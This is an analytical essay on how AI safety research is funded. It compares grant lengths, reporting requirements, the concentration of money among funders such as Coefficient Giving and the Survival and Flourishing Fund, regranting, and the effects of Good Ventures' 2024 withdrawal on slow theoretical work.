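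How much this matters depends on how long the research takes and when its results become useful. In the earlier example, the slow plan takes three years and has a 10% chance of being worth 50, while the safe plan produces a smaller result in each of three years. Suppose that neither plan faces reviews, and that AI developers need five years to use a successful theory from the slow plan but only one year to use a result from the safe plan. Suppose also that anything not in use when transformative AI arrives is worth nothing.

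| Chance that transformative AI arrives in any given year | Value of slow plan | Value of safe plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 2.40 |
| 5% | 3.32 | 2.06 |
| 10% | 2.15 | 1.76 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.25 |

The two plans are equally good when the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is between 13% and 14%. At 10%, the theory will probably come too late, because the chance that transformative AI arrives within eight years is about 57%. The slow plan is still the better choice because a success would be worth so much. If developers could use both kinds of result immediately, the yearly chance would have to exceed 46% before the safe plan was better. Most of the reduction in the slow plan's value therefore comes from the five years between finishing the theory and using it.

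Informed people still disagree about the date by decades, and that uncertainty improves the prospects of slow work. Suppose a funder thinks the chance of the date arriving in any given year is equally likely to be 2% or 20%. The chance of having at least eight years is 85% in the slower case and 17% in the faster one, which averages to 51%. Using the average yearly chance of 11% would give only 39%, because the possibility of a long wait raises the chance of having enough time by more than the possibility of a short wait lowers it.

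The calculation gives equal weight to success in either case. But if transformative AI comes early, fewer researchers will have had time to work on safety, and each useful result may matter more. A funder who believes this should put more money into work that can produce results soon. However, AI systems may also speed up mathematical research, as Resolution hopes, and so shorten the eight years. Both effects are hard to estimate, which is a reason to fund some faster work and some slower work.

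A funder who expects transformative AI in three years has good reason to prefer projects that can finish by then, but this doesn't justify six-month grants. Grantees still lose time whenever they have to apply for more money. With so little time left, a single three-year grant might be the best way to fund even the fast projects, if the funder is confident about who should get it.

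## Applications, reports and pressure for visible results

A researcher on a string of short grants spends part of each one applying for the next. Her funders may also want reports on the work in progress. Even if they don't, she will usually need something to show when she applies again.

The three funders ask for much less in reports than in applications, and all of them are interested in what an applicant has already done.

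### What each funder requires

Coefficient Giving mostly keeps track of grantees by talking to them. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy got in touch about every six months to hear about progress and problems, either by phone or through a form. For most grants this replaced formal reports. In one of its programmes, Open Philanthropy had a rough timetable for two-year grants:

- Six months: what was going well, what had gone wrong and whether the strategy had changed
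- One year: specific questions about the grant's goals
- 18 months: more questions about the goals, and a first conversation about renewal

Grantees didn't have to prepare anything formal for these conversations.

Some grantees owe written or financial reports, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. The requirements vary and are listed in each organisation's award documents, so an outsider can't tell what a particular grantee owes. Organisations also need approval for significant changes to their activities. If a grant is for a specific project and has an end date, the grantee must return any money it hasn't spent or committed by then, or request an extension at least a month ahead. Some grants have no end date, so a slow project can continue until the money runs out.

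Other reports are required by law. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pays some of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends, sometimes has to document how a recipient spends charitable money, for instance when the recipient is a foreign nonprofit. Coefficient Giving advises grantees to spend minimal time on these reports, which it rarely sees and doesn't consider when deciding whether to renew a grant.

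The informal phone calls matter much more than the formal reports. *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis 2018), a post on Open Philanthropy's blog, says that what staff learned from these calls played "a central part" in decisions about renewal. A grantee could therefore write the report quickly but might want to prepare carefully for the call.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) requires no reports and generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards. It only recommends grants, though, and whoever pays them can set further terms. A company, for instance, must use its grant for the purpose in its award letter unless it gets written permission to change it. The fund says that grantees must also, by default, release their work openly. This adds little burden for a theorist who already posts her work online, and it sets no deadline for producing something to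 release.

Applying to the fund has been much more work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form the fund has since replaced, warned that charities might need several sittings to collect the information. They had to supply an organisation chart, a list of salaries, a one-page budget and a long document about their history, which they could update and reuse in later rounds. They also had to list funders who had turned them down and guess why.

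Parts of the form suited slow research. Applicants stated how confident they were that they would stick to their spending plan, with percentages where possible, so a theorist could admit that she might abandon her current idea. But applicants could also add up to three links that the fund's advisers would find "legibly impressive", and a team with a published benchmark would have found it much easier to provide these than a theorist with only unpublished notes.

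The Long-Term Future Fund tried to make applying easier. When it began taking applications at any time, it said it would consider requests as small as $1,000 (*You can now apply to EA Funds anytime (LTFF and EAIF only)*). For its first round of 2025, it offered a fast-track application but warned that people who used it were less likely to be funded (*Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*).

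In a comment on *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, Bergal explained that several people had told the fund they weren't applying because it published a write-up of every grant. She thought an individual might reasonably worry about future employers, or want to keep a request for mental health support private. Making the write-ups optional changed what the public could read but didn't change what grantees told the fund.

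EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund with a plan to publish quarterly reports on its own grants, but announced no reporting terms for grantees.

### Fifty-five hours a year

Suppose a theorist works alone, through a fiscal sponsor. She has a two-year grant from Coefficient Giving and applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund every year. The table gives a rough estimate of her paperwork.

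| Task | Hours per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving application, once every two years | 10 | Coefficient Giving's estimate of 20 hours per application |
| Two calls with Coefficient Giving | 4 | Assumes two hours each, including preparation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund application | 25 | Assumption |
| Reports to the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 0 | The fund's stated policy |
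| Fiscal sponsor's paperwork and payment forms | 10 | Assumption |
| One report to whoever pays a grant | 6 | Assumption |
| Total | 55 | |

The 55 hours are about 3% of an 1,800-hour working year. If every assumed figure should be doubled, the total is 100 hours, still less than 6%. The two applications take 35 of the 55 hours. The calls and the report together take only ten, so a funder who abolished them would save her little more than a working day.

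The table leaves out the time applicants spend chasing answers. In the question session that Zhang ran in 2023, one critic complained that applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund could hear nothing for weeks after the fund's own deadline and have to send several emails to get an update. The managers agreed that they were too slow, though one doubted that other funders in the field were any faster.

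The need to show results could easily take more of her time than the paperwork. If she spends six weeks a year on a paper she would not otherwise have written, that is about 240 hours, more than four times what the paperwork takes. Some of that time is useful, because writing an idea up can expose mistakes and lets other people use it. But she may also choose an easier problem because it will produce a paper, and then she loses whatever she would have achieved on the harder one.

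### Judging researchers without reports

Light reporting gives researchers more freedom only if the funder is also patient when the grant ends. Open Philanthropy was sometimes patient in this way. Davis lists three organisations whose grants it renewed although they had neither clearly succeeded nor clearly failed: the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, Greater Greater Washington and the Niskanen Center. These renewals show grantee tolerance in practice, but all three organisations worked on American public policy, and an organisation with a staff can point to ordinary activity as a lone theorist can't.

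A funder that asks for no reports has to rely on a theorist's papers, posts and reputation when deciding whether to fund her again. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, estimating the value of a typical researcher in Zhang's session, described someone worth continuing to fund "based on their research output". When the fund supported Shahar Avin, who was developing role-playing exercises about AI strategy, the managers mentioned a report he had already written and recommendations from several people they trusted (*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, 2019). Those are sensible reasons to fund somebody, but a newcomer with a year of private notes has no finished report or trusted recommendations to offer.

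The problem is worse when the judges change. A new Recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund may learn about a theorist's dead ends only if the theorist describes them in her next application. The fund also doesn't give feedback to applicants it rejects, so a rejected theorist can't tell whether the judges disliked her idea or wanted more results. A lack of results is easier to fix, because she can publish something quickly.

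Speculators, who approve the fund's early grants, also have a reason to care how those grants are judged a few months later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) gives the example of Alice, a Speculator with a budget of $200,000 who approves a $50,000 grant. In the next round, the Recommenders' valuations imply that her grant did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had been as valuable as the round's best dollar. Tallinn decides how much to add back to the Speculators' budgets. In this example he adds $3 for each dollar of value, so Alice gets $99,000 and has $249,000 for future grants.

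If the Recommenders had valued the grant at only $10,000, Alice would have got $30,000 back, leaving her with $180,000. She breaks even at about $16,700. This arrangement rewards grants that other people will soon find convincing. It doesn't directly reward papers, because the Recommenders can value a theory grant highly without seeing any results. Alice can back an idea that only she understands, but she will probably lose part of her budget. The fund also warns that a poor evaluation can hurt the reputations of both the Speculator and the grantee.

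John Wentworth, a theorist supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, argued in a post at the end of 2024 that most of the field had settled on problems where progress is easy, rather than the ones most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared this to a man looking for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. This is one researcher's opinion, and many of his colleagues would say that they are working on the problems that matter. It also isn't evidence that funders caused the drift, since researchers may prefer tractable problems for their own reasons. Wentworth kept working on theory, and the fund supported him in 2025 without requiring reports.

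### What a funder can learn from reports

Better reports from grantees might have helped the Long-Term Future Fund answer some of the questions outsiders later asked about it. Sempere found too little information to judge six of the 23 early grants he reviewed. With a one-page report from each grantee, even a private one, the fund could have learned whether those six had failed. If the fund had held back half of the $100,000 video game grant until it received a report at the halfway point, it might have saved some of the money.

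The Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, releases the second payment of a two-year grant only after approving reports on the first year, which have to include any articles, presentations and media mentions. This would catch a grantee who had done nothing. A theorist whose first two attempts failed would lose only a few hours to reporting if the foundation accepts an honest account of them. But if it expects articles, she would have to produce them within the first year to receive the second payment.

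Newcomers may have the most to gain from private reports. A well-known researcher can get a grant based on past work and a few recommendations, whatever happened in the last year. Someone who has just finished a training programme needs another way to show that they worked seriously during a year without a paper, and a private report is one of the few available.

Open Philanthropy originally expected to review every grant in depth and publish the results. Davis explains that it gave up on detailed reports because closely tracking individual grants turned out not to be very informative. If a grant has a 50% chance of working and fails, the funder learns very little, because it already knew the grant could easily fail.

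That is a good argument against drawing conclusions from one failure, but a weaker one against keeping records. Suppose a funder makes ten independent grants and gives each a 50% chance of working. If its estimates are right, nine or more will fail only about 1% of the time. One failure would be unremarkable, but nine would strongly suggest that the funder was too optimistic. To notice this, the funder needs brief, comparable records of every grant, which take much less work than in-depth reviews.

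### How to report a failure

Under Davis's scheme, staff sorted what they heard from grantees into updates, lessons and impact. An update was any news that made a grant look better or worse, and a new paper counted only as an update. A lesson was anything that changed how the investigator thought about grantmaking. Impact meant a major milestone that had probably done some good in the world.

Protect the People, an Open Philanthropy grantee, hoped to get 150 Haitian farmers seasonal work in the United States in 2016 but managed only 58. Open Philanthropy didn't renew the grant, largely because American farmers were less interested than it had expected and the visa process was harder. Two of the participating farms later secured visas for 59 Haitian farmers, so the original verdict may have been too harsh. Open Philanthropy knows this only because someone kept following the work after the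 funding ended.

A theorist without a result could write a report in the same spirit. She might say that she tried to define what it means for a system to have a goal, and after four months noticed that a thermostat satisfied her definition just as well as a chess program did. She could add that the same problem rules out a family of similar definitions, and that she gives her repaired version a 20% chance of working. The report would take perhaps two hours to write. An expert could check the thermostat argument in an afternoon, and the funder could later score the 20% forecast.

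Other funders have made such reports less burdensome. The NFWF's *Reporting Requirements in Easygrants* describes interim reports with sections for accomplishments and lessons learned. The Open Society Foundations' *Grantee reporting menu* (2019) let grantees in one programme choose among several formats, provided they met some minimum requirements. According to *Our Support*, the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, a British charity, lets grantees submit a report they have already written for their trustees or another funder. If Coefficient Giving and whoever pays the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants both accepted such reports, the theorist with two funders would need to write only one.

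However, a funder shouldn't require a lesson from every grant. Davis expected most grants to produce none, and a grantee who has to report a lesson will write one even if there was nothing to learn.

Getting grantees to report honestly is harder. If the person who reads the report also decides on renewal, the theorist has a reason to make four months of failure sound like progress. If nobody who decides on renewal reads it, as with the reports to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, she can be frank but gets no credit for a good attempt that failed. A funder could collect the reports separately and let grantees attach them to their next application, although reviewers might then suspect anyone who left theirs out.

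## What happens when a few people decide

A researcher can safely be honest about a failed year if one funder's refusal wouldn't end the work. That requires other funders with money to spare and different opinions. AI safety gained several new funders in 2026, but a small number of people still control most of the money, and some funders share donors and judges.

### Shares of the money

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, using a mixture of published figures and guesses.

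| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Can a researcher apply uninvited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Mainly to calls on set topics |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Only to occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | By email, usually without a reply |
| Astralis Foundation | Blank | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Yes |
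| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Only to occasional calls |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Blank | $10M | Yes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund (2025: Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Yes |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and should provide about 54% in 2026. Funding across the whole list is as concentrated as if it came from about 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and about 3.0 in 2026. These figures are 1 divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares.

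These figures could be far off. Coefficient Giving allocated the $1 billion to catastrophic risks in general, not only AI, and warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. If only $500 million goes to AI, its share is 37%. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the largest new funder, is Manifund's estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Without the foundation, and counting the full $1 billion, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%. Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund.

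### Where else a theorist could go

Most of the new money is hard for an unknown researcher to reach. The six funders that take general applications together expect to give about $142 million in 2026, 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving's open calls in the autumn of 2026 covered training, events and new organisations, so a theorist who wanted time to think about one problem would have had trouble fitting any of them.

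Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. It says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that its private funds can support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". Those funds could suit slow research, but Longview usually has to find the researcher first. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million, is interested in cooperation between advanced AI systems, a subject with plenty of room for theory. It also finds most of its grantees itself.

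The other large newcomers look less promising for a theorist. The OpenAI Foundation focuses on biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Astralis mostly builds up AI safety and governance work in Asia and Europe. The Tactical Opportunities Fund aims to fill urgent gaps and has roughly one full-time staff member.

Some of the smaller funders are a better match. The GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin, supports people rather than set projects and aims to give a first response within 21 days. Its founder has committed €50 million, which should last three to seven years. ILIAD, which is not among the thirteen, funds foundational research by people inside and outside universities but doesn't publish grant sizes. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that accept correction. It gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants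 in its first round and has paid another $75,000 in prizes for finished work. Such prizes reward patient work, but only by people who can afford to do it before being paid.

### The case for one judge

Letting a few people decide has advantages for unusual research. Karnofsky wanted few people to make each decision because he thought committees would compromise. An idea with a 20% chance of persuading any one judge has only about a 6% chance of persuading a majority of five independent judges.

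A single person can also take responsibility for a problem over many years. Coefficient Giving hired Lewis Bollard to run its farm animal programme in 2015, and wrote publicly that he might be too inexperienced. He was still running it a decade later, and his employer credits his team's grants with improving the lives of billions of animals. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wants more staff to take on problems this way, but he warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors".

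The risk that researchers will choose projects to suit a funder grows with that funder's share of the money. A theorist choosing a problem in 2025 knew that one organisation controlled most of the grants and that its technical staff preferred experiments on existing models. She could sensibly choose an experiment even if she thought her theoretical work mattered more and no one had told her to drop it.

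A refusal from one funder may also hurt an applicant's chances with others. In his 2016 post, Karnofsky advised caution about projects that seem a natural fit for another funder, because that funder may have turned them down for good reasons. This caution makes sense for each funder individually, but it means one mistaken refusal can lead to several more.

Researchers also depend on particular staff staying in their jobs. Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving specialists in AI strategy left in 2025. At Schmidt Sciences, the head of the AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By 1 November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced winners from any of its three AI safety calls that year, although it was due to decide two of them in the summer. We don't know whether his departure caused the delay.

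### Three funders or one opinion

Suppose three funders each have a 20% chance of backing an unusual project. If they judge independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the project has about a 49% chance of support. If all three share one view, perhaps because they consult the same adviser, the chance of support is 20%. If they share a view half the time and judge independently the other half, it is about 34%.

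Independence can also lengthen a researcher's horizon. In the earlier three-year example, researchers had a 90% chance of renewal with a visible result and 30% without one, and the safe plan beat the slow one by 1.91 to 0.76. Now let the researcher apply to three such funders at each review, and suppose she needs only one of them to say yes:

- With nothing to show, her chance of renewal is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.
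- With a visible result, it is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%.

The slow plan is now worth about 2.51 and the safe plan about 2.24, so the slow plan has become the better choice even though none of the funders is more patient than before. If all three funders share one view, the result is the same as in the original example.

These calculations assume that the extra funders bring extra money. If one funder splits its budget into three and each part can afford to back the project only 6.7% of the time, the chance that at least one part backs it is about 19%, no better than before. Splitting a budget mostly helps people whom a particular judge would never fund.

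More funders also mean more chances to fund something harmful. If each independent funder has a 5% chance of approving a project that would do serious damage, the chance that at least one of three approves it is 14%. Among 100 unusual proposals, for example, 90 might be useful and ten harmful. If each funder approves useful ones 20% of the time and harmful ones 5% of the time, going from one funder to three adds an average of about 26 useful projects and 0.9 harmful ones. The added projects do more good than harm overall unless a typical harmful project does at least 28 times as much damage as a useful one does good. An AI safety project might do that much damage, for instance by helping a company build a dangerous system sooner.

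Funders can reduce this danger by discussing possible harms with each other while still judging a project's promise independently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now consults nine outside organisations about grants whose balance of benefit and harm is disputed. It asked for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants in 2026, but the organisations can't veto any of them.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

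In June 2024, Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), stopped funding several kinds of work. Open Philanthropy's staff did not make the decision. Good Ventures put the cuts at less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

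Good Ventures didn't list the areas, but commenters named work on wild animals and invertebrates, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologised to the affected grantees and invited other donors to help.

Moskovitz explained his reasons in the discussion below *An update from Good Ventures*, and objected when people reduced them to public relations. He wrote that energy, attention and political influence were "more finite than capital". He felt responsible for what grantees did with his money, and had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He therefore cut areas where he had little conviction and expected a lot of trouble. He would rather forgo some value than keep feeling responsible for work he didn't endorse, even if its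 expected value seemed positive.

A donor is entitled to make that choice, but it limits hits-based giving. Staff may calculate that a strange project is worth funding, and the donor may still find it too tiring to defend. Obscure research is especially likely to be turned down for this reason, because a $100,000 grant for a strange idea can take more of a donor's attention than $10 million for a respected laboratory.

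Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure lost access to Open Philanthropy's grants, argued that the policy worked as a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. He expected it to discourage people from following an argument wherever it led. Moskovitz relied on Habryka's account in accepting that his decisions had a "chilling effect", which he said he had not intended. Habryka had a stake in the dispute, and nobody in the discussion counted how many projects closed or shrank. But Berger agreed that he and his staff would now face somewhat tighter constraints on what they could fund.

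Habryka also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building alternatives to itself. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a scheme meant to let more donors give to such causes. He largely stopped work on Lightspeed after Open Philanthropy declined to pay for its development. Moskovitz also wanted more funders and regretted the lost time. One commenter doubted that Moskovitz could have everything he wanted, because a field with many funders has less control over projects that embarrass it.

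On 1 October 2025, more than 15 months after the withdrawal, Good Ventures became open again to funding digital minds research and, case by case, some work on the long-run future and right-of-centre AI policy. A researcher whose one-year grant began just before Good Ventures announced the withdrawal would have run out of money over the summer, however well the work was going.

Other funders filled part of the gap. Robert Long founded Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems, a few months after the withdrawal. According to Manifund, Eleos has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. In this case, there were other funders who already cared about the subject and could judge the work for themselves.

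Open Philanthropy is usually reluctant to provide more than half of a group's budget, which limits this kind of dependence. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), Karnofsky made an exception for groups where Open Philanthropy felt able to be the "only point of accountability". Suppose a group has a year's spending in reserve and its main funder leaves. The group can last one year if that funder provided its whole budget, or two years if the funder provided half and the other donors stay.

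### Shared money and shared judges

The other donors may not be as separate as they look. In 2026, Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Round. Manifund reports that the round's recommendations total $63.13 million, with Tallinn paying $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million (46%). Both also donate to Lightcone Commons.

A researcher whom Coefficient Giving turns down can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and still receive Moskovitz's money. Different people read the application, so the researcher does get a second opinion. But if Moskovitz loses much of his fortune or changes his mind about AI safety, both sources of funding can shrink at the same time.

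Some of the judges overlap as well. Lightcone Commons had confirmed 15 evaluators by 1 November, and at least five of them have also helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund or its successor. They include Mowshowitz, Habryka and Nate Soares, as well as Caleb Parikh, who helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund. This overlap helps a theorist whom one of them admires, but it leaves someone who has failed to impress them with fewer new people to apply to than they might expect from the number of funders.

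The link between Coefficient Giving and BlueDot is mostly financial. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 handed it a programme for people moving into AI safety careers. BlueDot's staff now make the programme's decisions, often within a fortnight. But BlueDot's grants for new projects last only six to twelve months, so they are better suited to starting a project quickly than to working on a long theoretical problem.

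Even in a system with many judges, the donors and organisers have the final say. The chief executive of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds admitted that it had not facilitated some grants its evaluators recommended in 2026. In October, the fund also withdrew its new recommendation for the theorist John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. It had already paid him a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest. Donors may reasonably refuse to support someone on such grounds, but this means that researchers planning several years of work can lose a grant after the judges have approved it.

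### Giving more people their own budgets

Regranting is another way to spread decisions among more people. In 2025, Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise $5 million and give starting budgets of $200,000 to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 to 20 others.

Its main argument is that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". Most people who work in a field know one or two promising researchers whom a foundation has never met, while a professional who has already funded the obvious candidates has to search more widely. Part-time regrantors are also easier to add than staff, because nobody has to hire or manage them.

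In October 2023, Robert Long was unsure whether he should ask for money to study AI consciousness. Joel Becker, a regrantor, gave him $7,200, which let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Manifund picked this example because it turned out well, but it is hard to imagine a large foundation noticing the same need in time.

Regranting is much less useful for a project that takes three years. Long's grant works out at about $75,000 a year, so three years at that rate would cost about $225,000, more than even a proven regrantor's proposed starting budget. Manifund described the typical grants in its 2025 programme as $5,000 to $50,000. A regrantor can fund an unknown theorist's first few months, but a larger funder then has to like the work enough to support it, as happened with Timaeus.

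There are also fewer independent opinions than regrantors. Manifund chooses them, and many of its best regrantors have worked at AI laboratories, so they may know the same people and agree about which research is useful. Manifund as a whole expects to give about $8 million in 2026, less than 0.5% of the listed total.

A large donor could go further and endow an independent regranting organisation, so that the donor couldn't take the money back after a change of mind. Moskovitz had once proposed something similar, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for the grants. As an example, he said that many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney. He hadn't voted for the man, but in 2019 he had funded a group, for unrelated work, that later supported the district attorney. Habryka agreed that an endowment wouldn't protect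 Moskovitz's reputation, but thought it would still have made funding more diverse.

### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving is doubtful about regranting for a different reason. It regrants on a large scale where it sees a distinctive case for it, but doesn't think that moving grantmakers from its own payroll to a grantee's saves much. This is a fair point about professional staff, but less convincing about Manifund's regrantors, who have other jobs and come across most of their grants through those jobs.

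Coefficient Giving worries more about finding enough good people. Some candidates it wants could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, doing safety work they consider about as useful as grantmaking. It is considering higher pay but won't match the companies. Helping to start an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than giving money to an existing one, although it may do more good later.

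Manifund estimates that the thirteen funders have the equivalent of only about 140 full-time staff for this work, including support staff, and that 75 of them are at Coefficient Giving. That is one person for every $13 million. Someone who gave away $13 million a year in grants of $50,000 would have to make about 260 grants, or more than one every working day. Making ten large grants to organisations with managers and accounts is much easier. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a proposal for a shared database of projects, predicts that the established funders will be best at larger grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks. When its backers ran a $1 million round for smaller projects, 581 applied and 33 received money.

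More donors may not make grantmaking bolder, either. Berger expects that managing more money for more people will tempt Coefficient Giving to become cautious. He hopes to resist this by giving staff more autonomy and approving low-risk grants faster. New funders also tend to hire experienced grantmakers from existing ones, as the OpenAI Foundation did from Schmidt Sciences, so the same people can end up judging applications.

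The shortage of grantmakers is a good reason to make fewer decisions, but it doesn't justify short grants. Even if a three-year grant takes twice as long to evaluate as a one-year grant, it takes a third less work than evaluating the same researcher for three one-year grants.
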